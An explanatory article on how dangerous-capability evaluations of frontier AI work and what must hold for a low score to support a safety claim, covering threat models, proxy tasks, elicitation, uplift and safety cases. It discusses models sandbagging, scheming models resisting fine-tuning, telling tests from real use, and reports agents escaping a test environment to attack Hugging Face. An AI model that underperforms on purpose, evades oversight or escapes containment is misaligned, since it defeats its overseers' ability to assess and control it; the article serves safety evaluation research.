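# Dangerous-capability evaluations: what must be true for a low score to show that an AI model is safe

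## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and how they are used

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run these tests on their most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and some governments run their own. Most tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the automation of AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control of it, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies.

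A high score is a reason to add safeguards or hold a model back. Developers offer a low score as evidence that a model is safe enough to release without extra safeguards. That inference depends on whether the testers thought of the relevant threats, chose tasks that track the real ability, and brought out the model's best performance. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, argues for making such assumptions explicit.

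### Why developers have to test

Developers choose a model's architecture, data and training method, but they have only imperfect control over which abilities it acquires during training. A model can therefore become skilled in deception, cyberattack or weapons design without its developer intending it, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out.

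Developers may not know everything a model can do when they finish training it. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better at some problems. Developers can train smaller models first and extrapolate from them, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) raised the hope that dangerous capabilities could be predicted from a model's data, algorithm and computing power. But some abilities appear only at larger scale, so developers still need to check these forecasts against the model itself.

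### From a threat to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of who acts, by what steps and against what target. For example, a person with little technical training might use a model to lock a small firm's files and demand a ransom. The attacker has to find a weak point in the firm's network, get in, obtain administrator rights, move from machine to machine until they reach the files, and finish before anyone notices. Testers write out these details with the help of security specialists, because the details determine what they should measure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the problem as a ladder. Every attacker already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or access, and the model matters to the extent that it supplies missing ones. A novice is missing nearly all the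 technical rungs, far more than a state hacking unit, which is missing few.

Testers cannot responsibly let a model attack a real firm, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe and gradable substitutes. A common one in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. A cyber range is a larger task in which the model must work its way through a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one named The Last Ones to imitate an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which is close to what the novice has in mind. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, 2026).

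The tasks have to fit the attacker as well as the target. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests taking prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users when the threat model involves an inexperienced attacker. AISI also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one area is not enough to judge how much the model would help in the others.

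Testers next try to bring out the model's best performance, a step called capability elicitation. They rewrite the prompts, adjust the model's settings and sometimes fine-tune it, which means training it further on similar tasks. They place it in a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, keep notes and recover from errors. They also try to get round the model's safeguards, or have the developer switch them off, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. A model tuned on the test tasks themselves will score too high, so AISI uses one set of tasks for elicitation and another for scoring.

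The testers then compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer or a regulator says stronger safeguards are needed. In this example, the threshold might be that the model enables a person without security training to take over a small company network. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method of mapping each threshold to a measurable score on a suite of tasks. Suppose the developer sets the threshold score at two complete takeovers of the simulated network in ten attempts. A model that gets past the first machine eight times but never reaches the files scores zero and falls below the threshold, although its eight partial successes are worth knowing about. To interpret a score, testers also need baselines, which are scores from novices, experts or earlier models on the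 same tasks.

If a model scores below the threshold, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to cause the harm being tested for and needs no special safeguards. Shah and colleagues describe this as the typical use of the tests. If the model scores above the threshold, the developer can train it to refuse requests for help with attacks, monitor accounts for misuse, restrict access to vetted users, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. Shevlane and colleagues add more drastic responses, including changing the training method, training a weaker model instead, and pausing a training run. They also recommend testing again after release, because users find new ways to employ a model and developers update it or connect it to new tools.

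Few models need the full procedure. If a new model does consistently worse on standard tests than one already judged safe, the developer may stop there. Otherwise, in the sequence the Frontier Model Forum outlines, testers look at bottlenecks, the steps that currently prevent an attack. If the model appears able to remove them all, testers simulate a large part of the attack from end to end. AISI has piloted a similar approach, in which automated tests take a few days and any concerning results lead to manual work that can take several weeks. AISI considers it an open question how often the quick tests produce false negatives, which wrongly suggest that a capability is absent.

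### The main formats

Question sets resemble written exams, with multiple-choice or open answers. One widely used example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, covers knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber threats. Question sets are quick to run, but they measure a model's knowledge better than they measure what someone could do with it.

In agent tasks, the model receives tools and a goal and works through many steps on its own. Examples include capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges.

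In expert red-teaming, specialists use the model to see how far it will help them get, either through the fixed steps of a scenario or towards a broad goal such as making a lot of money. Unlike an automated test, specialists can follow up on an interesting answer, but they usually try each scenario only once.

A human uplift trial compares people who have access to a model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. It comes closest to answering the question about the novice, because it measures how people perform with the model's help. It is also slow and expensive, and the organisers have to find a harmless task whose results still show something about the harmful one.

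### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. If *p*₀ is the share who succeed without the model and *p*₁ is the share who succeed with it, uplift can be measured as the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices can take over a practice network with a search engine, and that 30 of another 100 can do it with the model. The difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 3. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same result.

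| Success with usual tools | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20 points | 3 |
| 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 2 points | 3 |
| 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 20 points | 1.3 |

For estimating harm, the difference between success rates with and without the model is usually more useful than their ratio. If 50 people attempt an attack, a difference of 20 percentage points means about ten additional successes, and a difference of 2 points means one. The ratio shows the relative change, but it becomes unreliable when very few people succeed without the model. A rise from one success to three could easily be chance, and the ratio is undefined if nobody in the comparison group succeeds.

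Some trials report an odds ratio instead, which readers often mistake for a ratio of success rates. If *p* is the success rate, the odds of success are *p* / (1 − *p*). CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that odds ratio would imply about 34% in the model group, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% had succeeded, it would imply about 82%, or 1.6 times as many. The study's outcome was a written protocol, so the result doesn't show how many participants could recover a virus in a laboratory.

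### Misuse, autonomous harm and the question of tendency

The example of the novice is a case of misuse, in which a person supplies the intention and the model supplies skill. A model can also cause harm by acting on its own against its developer's intentions. In that case there is no novice whose performance testers could compare with and without the model, so they have to find out what the model can do unaided. They also have to consider abilities that would be of little interest to a criminal. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence and weapons acquisition. The list also includes situational awareness, which covers a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use, and self-proliferation, which covers breaking out of its environment and obtaining the computing resources to run elsewhere.

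One test can bear on both kinds of harm. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A novice with that model would need much less skill than before, but would still have to get past the safeguards on the public version, gain a first foothold in the network and evade any active defenders. The evidence on gaining a foothold is incomplete because a setup error started the models further inside the simulated network than AISI had intended.

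Zero Energy measured what the models could do when told to attack a network, not their propensity to attack one unprompted. Shevlane and colleagues assign questions of propensity to alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. A model can have a harmful propensity without much ability to act on it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured whether models would attempt to persuade people on harmful topics, whether or not they succeeded, and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to talk a user into joining the terrorist group ISIS. This result is worrying evidence about the model's safeguards, but it does not show how many people the model could recruit.

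Refusal rates are often confused with measures of capability. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), two older OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, but o1 complied with only 10–15% of dangerous requests, against 50% for GPT-4o. Ability and refusal can also rise together. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that never solved Zero Energy. Capability tests exclude refusals as far as possible, on the reasoning that if a model cannot do something even when it tries, its willingness makes no difference.

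### Origins and present use

The practice took shape in 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, ARC Evals tested whether the model could proliferate on its own. ARC Evals was then a team at the Alignment Research Center and later became the independent organisation METR. Shevlane and colleagues made the general case for such tests in May. By December, the *Gemini* (2023) technical report had a section on dangerous capabilities, which showed that Google's models solved entry-level capture-the-flag challenges but struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the company's tests more fully in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

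Over the same period, companies began to publish frameworks that tie test results to decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared in late 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had their own by April 2025.

In 2026, evaluation results help determine which safeguards a model needs and who may use its full abilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed stricter isolation and monitoring around GPT-6 Astra after judging that it had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. Governments also use the results. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra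 cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

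## The argument from a low score to a safety claim

A developer who releases a model because it scored low on dangerous-capability tests is making an inability argument: the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. The score alone does not establish this. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The testers have identified every way in which the model could cause the harm.
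2. A model that could cause the harm in any of those ways would also be able to pass the proxy tasks.
3. If the model were able to pass the proxy tasks, the testers would have got it to pass them.
4. The model did not pass.
5. Therefore, the model cannot cause the harm.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But running the test supplies only the fourth premise. In *Declare and Justify*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute name the other three: comprehensive threat modelling, proxy task validity and adequate capability elicitation. They don't claim that the list is exhaustive.

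A low score on a proxy task is reassuring only if any model that could do the dangerous task would also pass the proxy. The reverse doesn't have to hold, so a model that passes may still be unable to do the dangerous task. Suppose testers check whether a model can write working attack code as a proxy for whether it can break into a company's systems. A model that writes poor code but can talk an employee into revealing a password will fail the test and still get in. Difficult proxies make this problem worse, because a dangerous model may fail them for reasons unrelated to the attack. A checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who notices that a proxy task is particularly hard and replaces it with an easier one.

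### Misuse and autonomous harm

Barnett and Thiergart think that each assumption is easier to justify for misuse than for harm by a model acting on its own. To rule out misuse, testers have to do at least as well as the people who might misuse the model, whereas to rule out autonomous harm they have to match the model itself.

To model the threat of misuse, testers need to find every method a malicious person could find. They can ask specialists who know how such people work, although this is difficult when the attacker is a well-resourced state. A model acting alone may notice methods that no human has considered.

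The same difference affects the proxy tasks. If testers understand an attack as well as the attackers do, they can work out which skills it requires and test for them. But a model might reach the same result in a nonhuman way that doesn't require those skills.

To elicit a model's abilities, testers can fine-tune a version that has had no safety training, while the public has only monitored access. To assess autonomous harm, testers would need to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and they have no human standard for judging when they have reached it. The model might also deliberately underperform.

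Developers may still fail to justify the assumptions behind a safety claim about misuse. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, judged it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time were overlooking important threats or failing to bring out models' full capabilities. They also point out that the testers' advantage over attackers depends on security. If someone steals the model's weights, or the developer publishes them, attackers can fine-tune the model too.

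Barnett and Thiergart's case about autonomous harm rests mostly on what a model could do that testers would miss, and they don't show that any model has done it. Developers have nonetheless tried to argue that models lack the abilities needed for such harm, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one attempt, which concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on the particular tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. These were qualitative judgements by a team that had little contact with Google DeepMind. Still, the weakness they found was in the step from test results to real ability, which Barnett and Thiergart also doubted.

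### A cyber safety case, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes that the practice comes from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies it to an inability argument for cyberattacks. The template describes a hypothetical system and contains no test results, but it shows where the argument relies on assumptions.

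The template starts with a broad claim and replaces it with more specific ones until evidence can support them directly. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check, such as a claim about a test score. The safety of each step depends on a further assumption, which the template includes as a side-claim. For example, if a developer splits a risk into four parts, the side-claim is that those parts cover the whole risk. A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument.

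The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split this into a claim about conventional attacks and a claim about novel ones. Nobody knows yet what to test for with novel attacks, so instead of testing, the developer promises to watch for them, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the system offline in an emergency. Part of this inability argument therefore depends on the developer's future conduct. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur before monitoring detects it and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model's weights can't withdraw it.

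The template divides the claim about conventional attacks into risk models, its term for threat models, and traces one of them down to the evidence. In this risk model, the attacker has technical skills but little or no knowledge of security, as a data analyst might, and the target is critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the system cannot raise this person's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

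The developer next replaces the claim about the data analyst with the claim that the system scores below the apprentice's level on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The developer then chooses a format, such as agent tasks or a human uplift trial. The lowest level of the argument contains the results and a second review to catch errors in running or interpreting the tests.

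The three assumptions appear as side-claims along the way:

| Assumption | Side-claim | Proposed evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | The developer has chosen adequate risk models | Risk modelling or review by outside experts | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| Proxy tasks | If the system scores below the threshold, the risk model is of no concern | Experiments with people of known skill; expert judgement | Testers may choose tasks the system does badly on; combined scores may hide real ability |
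| Elicitation | Testers drew out as much ability as the risk model requires | Records of the work, audits, fine-tuning, monitoring of new techniques | Others may keep their improvements secret; states may have better training data; a scheming model might resist fine-tuning |

Goemans and colleagues leave three further side-claims without evidence. Each asserts that a list is complete.

One assumption is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all possible attacks. Goemans and colleagues' definitions leave a gap, although they consider the assumption logically true because the two categories are opposites. They define a conventional attack as one that uses well-understood techniques that are already in use, and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI abilities in currently unknown ways. An attack using a technique that researchers understand but nobody has used yet fits neither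 definition. A developer could close this gap by defining novel attacks as all attacks that aren't conventional.

The other two are claims of fact, so rewording won't make them true. The first is that only the choice of tasks and the choice of thresholds matter when judging the proxies. The second is that under-elicitation has two key sources, sandbagging and "prosaic" under-elicitation. The template defines the prosaic kind as falling short of what the attacker could foreseeably achieve. If someone invents a much better scaffold a year later that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, then the original test under-elicited the model, but neither category covers the failure.

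Goemans and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

### What successes and failures show

A single success shows that a model can do a task. To show that it can't, testers would have to rule out every prompt, scaffold and form of training that might have worked, and they can only try some of them. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds.

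Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of vulnerability. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. The 5% score was accurate for the first test but far below the limit of the model's ability.

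A low score is still evidence of safety to the extent that a dangerous model would probably have scored higher. To rely on it, testers need good reasons to think that they would have found the dangerous ability if the model had it. The three assumptions describe what those reasons have to cover.

A high score also leaves questions open, even if it isn't the result of a leaked answer or a grading error. A model that solves 60% of a standard set of cyber problems will probably solve a similar share of other problems of the same kind, but attackers' real targets may be different. The model could do worse against a real network, or better if an attacker finds a method that the test didn't allow. The model may also add little to what attackers can already do. For example, the vulnerability-finding tasks in the template of Goemans and colleagues include flaws that existing software tools can detect.

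Real harm also depends on the attacker, the safeguards and, for autonomous harm, the model's propensity to act, so a high score doesn't measure how much harm would follow.

### An invented example

A made-up example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose that a developer's threat models are complete with probability 0.9. If they are, the proxy tasks are valid with probability 0.85. If both of those assumptions hold, elicitation is adequate with probability 0.9. The probability that all three hold is

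0.9 × 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 0.69.

Suppose also that the test always catches a dangerous model when all three hold and always misses it otherwise. It then misses about 31% of dangerous models. Suppose further that a safe model scores low 95% of the time, and that before testing, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous.

Of 10,000 models in this position, 2,000 would be dangerous, and about 623 of those would score low. The other 8,000 would be safe, and 7,600 of those would score low. Dangerous models would therefore account for 623 of the 8,223 low scores, so a low score reduces the probability of danger from 20% to about 7.6%. If the test missed only 5% of dangerous models, they would account for 100 of 7,700 low scores, or 1.3%. To achieve that miss rate with all three assumptions equally likely to hold, the developer would need each to hold with a probability of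 about 0.983.

In general, if *d* is the probability of danger before the test, *m* is the share of dangerous models that score low and *s* is the share of safe models that score low, then

P(dangerous | low score) = *dm* / (*dm* + (1 − *d*)*s*).

The example is much simpler than a real case. The table shows what happens when one number changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Dangerous models missed | Danger after a low score |
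|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 7.6% |
| When an assumption fails, the test still catches half of dangerous models | 16% | 3.9% |
| When all assumptions hold, the test catches only 90% of dangerous models | 38% | 9.1% |
| All three assumptions hold for only 40% of dangerous models | 60% | 13.6% |
| The probability of danger before the test is 50% | 31% | 25% |

In the original example, the test fails if any assumption is false. This is too pessimistic, because testers who overlook one threat may still detect a dangerous model if it does well on tasks designed for another. In the example, the test is also perfect when all the assumptions hold, which is too optimistic because even a well-designed test can miss an ability by chance.

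The change in the 40% row is more worrying. The probabilities have to describe dangerous models, and the assumptions may fail more often for them than for models in general. A model that can invent new forms of attack is more likely to find one that the testers overlooked. A developer that bases its confidence on experience with weaker models could easily set the probabilities too high.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct here because each one assumes that the earlier assumptions hold. If a developer instead estimated the three separately, the probability that all three hold could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85, depending on how much the failures overlap. The probability of danger after a low score would then be 8.4% at the low end of that range and 3.8% at the high end. Barrett, Fox and colleagues apply both multiplication and the cautious lower limit to a small part of a cyber safety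 case with seven components. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. They warn that these methods penalise thoroughness, because every additional uncertain claim lowers the overall confidence even if it makes the reasoning clearer.

If the testers have overlooked a threat, repeating the same tasks won't reveal it, and the probability of danger will stay at about 7.6%. A second test with different weaknesses helps much more. If the two tests failed independently and each had the error rates in the example, two low scores would reduce the probability to about 2.6%. But their failures will probably overlap if both tests come from the same team or draw on the same threat models.

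The example also divides models into dangerous and safe, when danger is a matter of degree. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model it as a scale. If a model's true level is *y* and the threshold is *y*\*, the probability that testers fail to notice that it has crossed the threshold is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*.

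Here *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity of the tests at each level of danger. Suppose the sensitivity is 3 at every level. Testers would then miss a model one unit above the threshold about 5% of the time, but a model only a tenth of a unit above it about 74% of the time. Reporting a single miss rate would obscure the fact that testers are most likely to miss models that have only just become dangerous.

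Finally, nobody has measured the probabilities that such calculations need. Barrett, Fox and colleagues asked 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play different experts and estimate the probability that each defeater in the cyber template held. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the eight defeaters, and 19% for the possibility that a scheming model could get past fine-tuning. These estimates are weak evidence about the defeaters, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect further work on a safety case to deal with most of the defeaters. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view.

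### Whether to halt without justification

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* that any regulation based on evaluations should require developers to justify their assumptions and to publish them unless doing so would be dangerous. Outside experts would then review the justifications. If a developer provides no list of assumptions, or the reviewers find its justifications inadequate, development should stop. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability", a standard that the 0.69 in the example would not meet.

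This rule is demanding. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say it is unclear how anyone could justify assuming full elicitation for autonomous harm. If no one can, a developer could not continue with a high-risk system on the basis of low scores, however many tests it ran. The developer would need another kind of argument, for example that its safeguards would contain the model even if the model had the dangerous ability, and that argument would also rest on assumptions.

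Goemans and colleagues accept that some of the claims in their template could be false and that the template doesn't guarantee safety. They defend imperfect safety cases by arguing that developers already rely on inability arguments, usually without writing them down. A written argument makes developers reason more carefully and lets critics identify the exact claim they reject. Barrett, Fox and colleagues came to a similar view after trying to put numbers on the cyber case. They found the totals hard to trust but thought that producing them could still improve the argument.

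This benefit may be limited. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers now work under pressure to move quickly and can use AI to generate documents that look coherent. A safety case used to be good evidence that its authors understood the system, but it may no longer be. If it isn't, a polished document could give decision-makers the false sense of security that Barnett and Thiergart fear.

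Both sides want developers to state their assumptions, but they disagree about what should happen when an assumption lacks support. Under the safety-engineering method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues use, until the developer resolves a serious doubt about a claim, every claim that depends on that one counts as unsupported, including the claim that the system is safe. By that standard, a safety case with unresolved doubts of this kind, called defeaters, can help a developer find problems but can't justify a release.

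The invented example shows why the defence of imperfect safety cases isn't a full answer to the demand to halt. If writing out the argument leads the developer to see that its proxy tasks are the weakest part, and to improve them until the 0.85 becomes 0.95, the probability of danger after a low score falls from 7.6% to 5.7%. The safety case has improved the decision, but someone still has to decide whether 5.7% is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues leave that judgement outside their template because it also depends on the system's benefits.

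## Threat models: how they are built and whether they are complete

A developer that relies on a low score has to defend the claim that its threat models cover every way the model could cause the harm. How well it can defend that claim depends on how it built the threat models and how hard it looked for gaps.

### From an attacker to a bottleneck

Goemans and colleagues build threat models by combining lists of actors, methods and targets. The actors range from novices to well-resourced states, the methods include targeted phishing and writing malware, and the targets range from poorly defended organisations to hardened national infrastructure. A developer that listed five actors, six methods and four targets would have 120 combinations, far more than it could test in depth.

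*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) shows how testers can narrow the choice. In its example, an official deciding whether to allow the deployment of an AI system worries that the system might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned only with attacks in the coming year, on infrastructure in one jurisdiction, by insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure's operators. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, testers don't need to model an attack on one.

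The testers then break the attack into steps and ask which ones the insider can't manage alone. An insider can already program, knows something about the systems and is probably inside the network, so a model that helps with those things adds little. Gekker and colleagues test whether the model can help the insider move from one machine to another while keeping the ability to run malicious code. Their threshold is doing this with a high probability of evading standard security software.

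Testers look for the bottleneck because help with that step can raise an attack's chance of success the most. Suppose, for illustration, that the insider has an 80% chance of writing working code, then a 5% chance of reaching the control systems unnoticed, and then a 50% chance of causing an outage. The whole attack has a 2% chance of success. A model that raises the chance of writing working code to 95% raises the total to only 2.4%, but a model that raises the chance of reaching the control systems unnoticed to 50% raises the total to 20%.

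The bottleneck depends on the actor. An outsider planning the same attack would first have to get into the network, so a model that was good at finding a way in would help the outsider a great deal but the insider hardly at all.

Each time testers narrow a threat model, they exclude some threats. A low score on the insider's bottleneck is no evidence about outsiders. The official can reasonably ignore other countries' power stations, but a developer that releases a model worldwide can't. Gekker and colleagues say that defining every threat model in advance is often unfeasible, and recommend refining the list as testing continues.

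### The capability graph

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe a structure that they think underlies most dangerous-capability evaluations. Their paper, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, is about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, but the same structure fits misuse.

Testers can draw a graph with a capability at each node and arrows to show which capabilities depend on or influence others. The arrows never form a loop. They then design tasks to measure the capabilities, use the results to estimate the probability that the model can do each task, and combine these estimates into a probability that it has the dangerous capability at the top of the graph. In practice, according to Balesni and colleagues, testers usually don't draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities.

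For the insider, the capability at the top might be shutting down a power station. This depends on reaching the control systems, which depends on obtaining a colleague's access rights. The model could help the insider get these rights by finding a flaw in the software or by writing a message that persuades the colleague to hand over a password.

The graph must meet two completeness conditions. Capability set completeness requires it to include every capability that could let the AI system cause harm in the given setting. If the testers never think of the persuasive message, the graph fails this condition. Task suite completeness requires tasks that cover every capability in the graph, or good grounds for thinking that a model that does poorly on the existing tasks would also do poorly on the missing ones. If the message is in the graph but nobody tests how persuasive the model is, the tasks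 fail this condition unless models that are weak at hacking are reliably weak at persuasion too. Balesni and colleagues warn that inability in one area often doesn't carry over straightforwardly to related tasks.

Some omissions are more dangerous than others. If testers leave out a step that no attacker could avoid, they will overestimate the danger, because the attack is harder than they think. If they leave out an alternative route, they will underestimate it. Suppose that two known routes each have a 1% chance of working and that an overlooked third route has a 30% chance. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the testers will put the chance that at least one works at

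1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%,

when it is really

1 − 0.99² × 0.7 ≈ 31%.

Testers with limited time should therefore prioritise finding other routes over finding further steps along the routes they already know. Balesni and colleagues recommend investing heavily in threat modelling, consulting a diverse set of experts and updating the graph regularly, but they acknowledge that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that the graph is complete.

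### Testing the easiest threats first

Goemans and colleagues propose an alternative to testing every threat. A developer should try to identify all the unacceptable threats but test at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the model can't enable even those, the researchers think it is unlikely to be highly dangerous in other ways.

This reasoning works if harder attacks require every skill that easier ones require. Suppose that breaking into a small firm takes skills A and B, and breaking into a power company takes A, B and C. A model that can't break into the small firm lacks A or B, so it can't break into the power company either. To rely on this argument, a developer would have to show that every untested attack requires all the skills needed for at least one attack that the model failed.

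Many attacks aren't related in this way. An easy attack might require charming an employee and running a simple program, while a hard one might require finding an unknown software flaw without speaking to anybody. A model that was poor at persuasion but very good at analysing code would fail at the easy attack and succeed at the hard one. Such a mix of abilities is plausible because, as CSIS points out, AI development favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, so models improve unevenly.

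The ranking also reflects what people find difficult. A person would avoid a method that took 10,000 tedious attempts, and a specialist might leave it off the list. But the tedium is no obstacle for a model that can make the attempts with few resources.

The argument has another weakness when the model is helping someone, because that person may already be an expert. An expert may be missing only one rung of the CSIS ladder, and a model may supply it even if it can't supply the many rungs a novice is missing. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models of genetic sequences to design thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable viruses. The work required experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so the same tools would have been of little use to a beginner. A developer that tested such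 a model only with beginners could wrongly conclude that it added nothing.

The argument also does not cover attackers who become more productive without becoming more skilled. A model might let a competent criminal attack a hundred firms in the time it used to take to attack one. Goemans and colleagues list this as a topic for further research. Testing the easiest threats first is still sensible, because if a model passes those tests, the inability argument already fails.

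### Known and novel attacks

A developer can rank only the attacks it has thought of, so in the template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer tests for conventional attacks but only monitors for novel ones.

The monitoring covers how people use the system and what attackers are doing more generally. The developer would probably need help from governments and specialist firms, and it could join schemes in which organisations share information about attacks.

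Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no release of a language model had led to a novel cyberattack and that the possibility remained speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Such attacks are therefore no longer speculative, although the incident doesn't contradict the claim about releases, because the models were still being tested.

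The attack doesn't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI found that the agents behaved much as human attackers do in a coordinated operation. But hundreds of agents had organised themselves without human direction, which was new. A developer could have tested for every conventional step and still not anticipated the combination. OpenAI draws a similar lesson for defenders, who may miss an attack route if they assess each weakness separately.

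The developer also has to notice an attack in time to stop it. It can estimate how much time it has for a conventional attack, but it has little basis for estimating the speed of a novel attack that nobody has described.

### Looking for gaps

Since monitoring may be too slow, developers need to find as many threats as they can beforehand. They have several ways to check whether their list is complete, but each misses some kinds of threat.

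Panels of outside experts can suggest threats that a developer's own staff have missed. They are most useful when their members have worked on different problems, because a panel made up only of security researchers will tend to suggest attacks that security researchers know about. Experience with human attackers may also be a poor guide to what a model would do on its own.

Even when someone suggests a credible threat, developers may not test for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability most closely only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that OpenAI can make or adopt a test that closely tracks the potential harm. OpenAI studies some other dangers as "research categories", partly because their threat models aren't developed enough to base measurements on. This is a reasonable way to organise testing, but it leaves the threats that are hardest to test off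 the list of tested threats.

Governments can tell developers about attack methods that are otherwise secret, but an intelligence agency knows most about the adversaries it watches. It can't report a method that no one has tried, and it may withhold one that it uses itself. Outside reviewers may also be unable to check a threat model based on secret evidence.

Engineers in other industries use hazard analysis, which replaces open-ended brainstorming with a fixed set of questions. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts list the parts of a system, work out how each part could fail and trace the effects. Analysts applying FMEA to an environment for testing AI models would ask what happens if the barrier between a model and the internet fails. FMEA is weaker at finding harm that arises when every part works as designed, for example when two models use a permitted service to exchange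 information.

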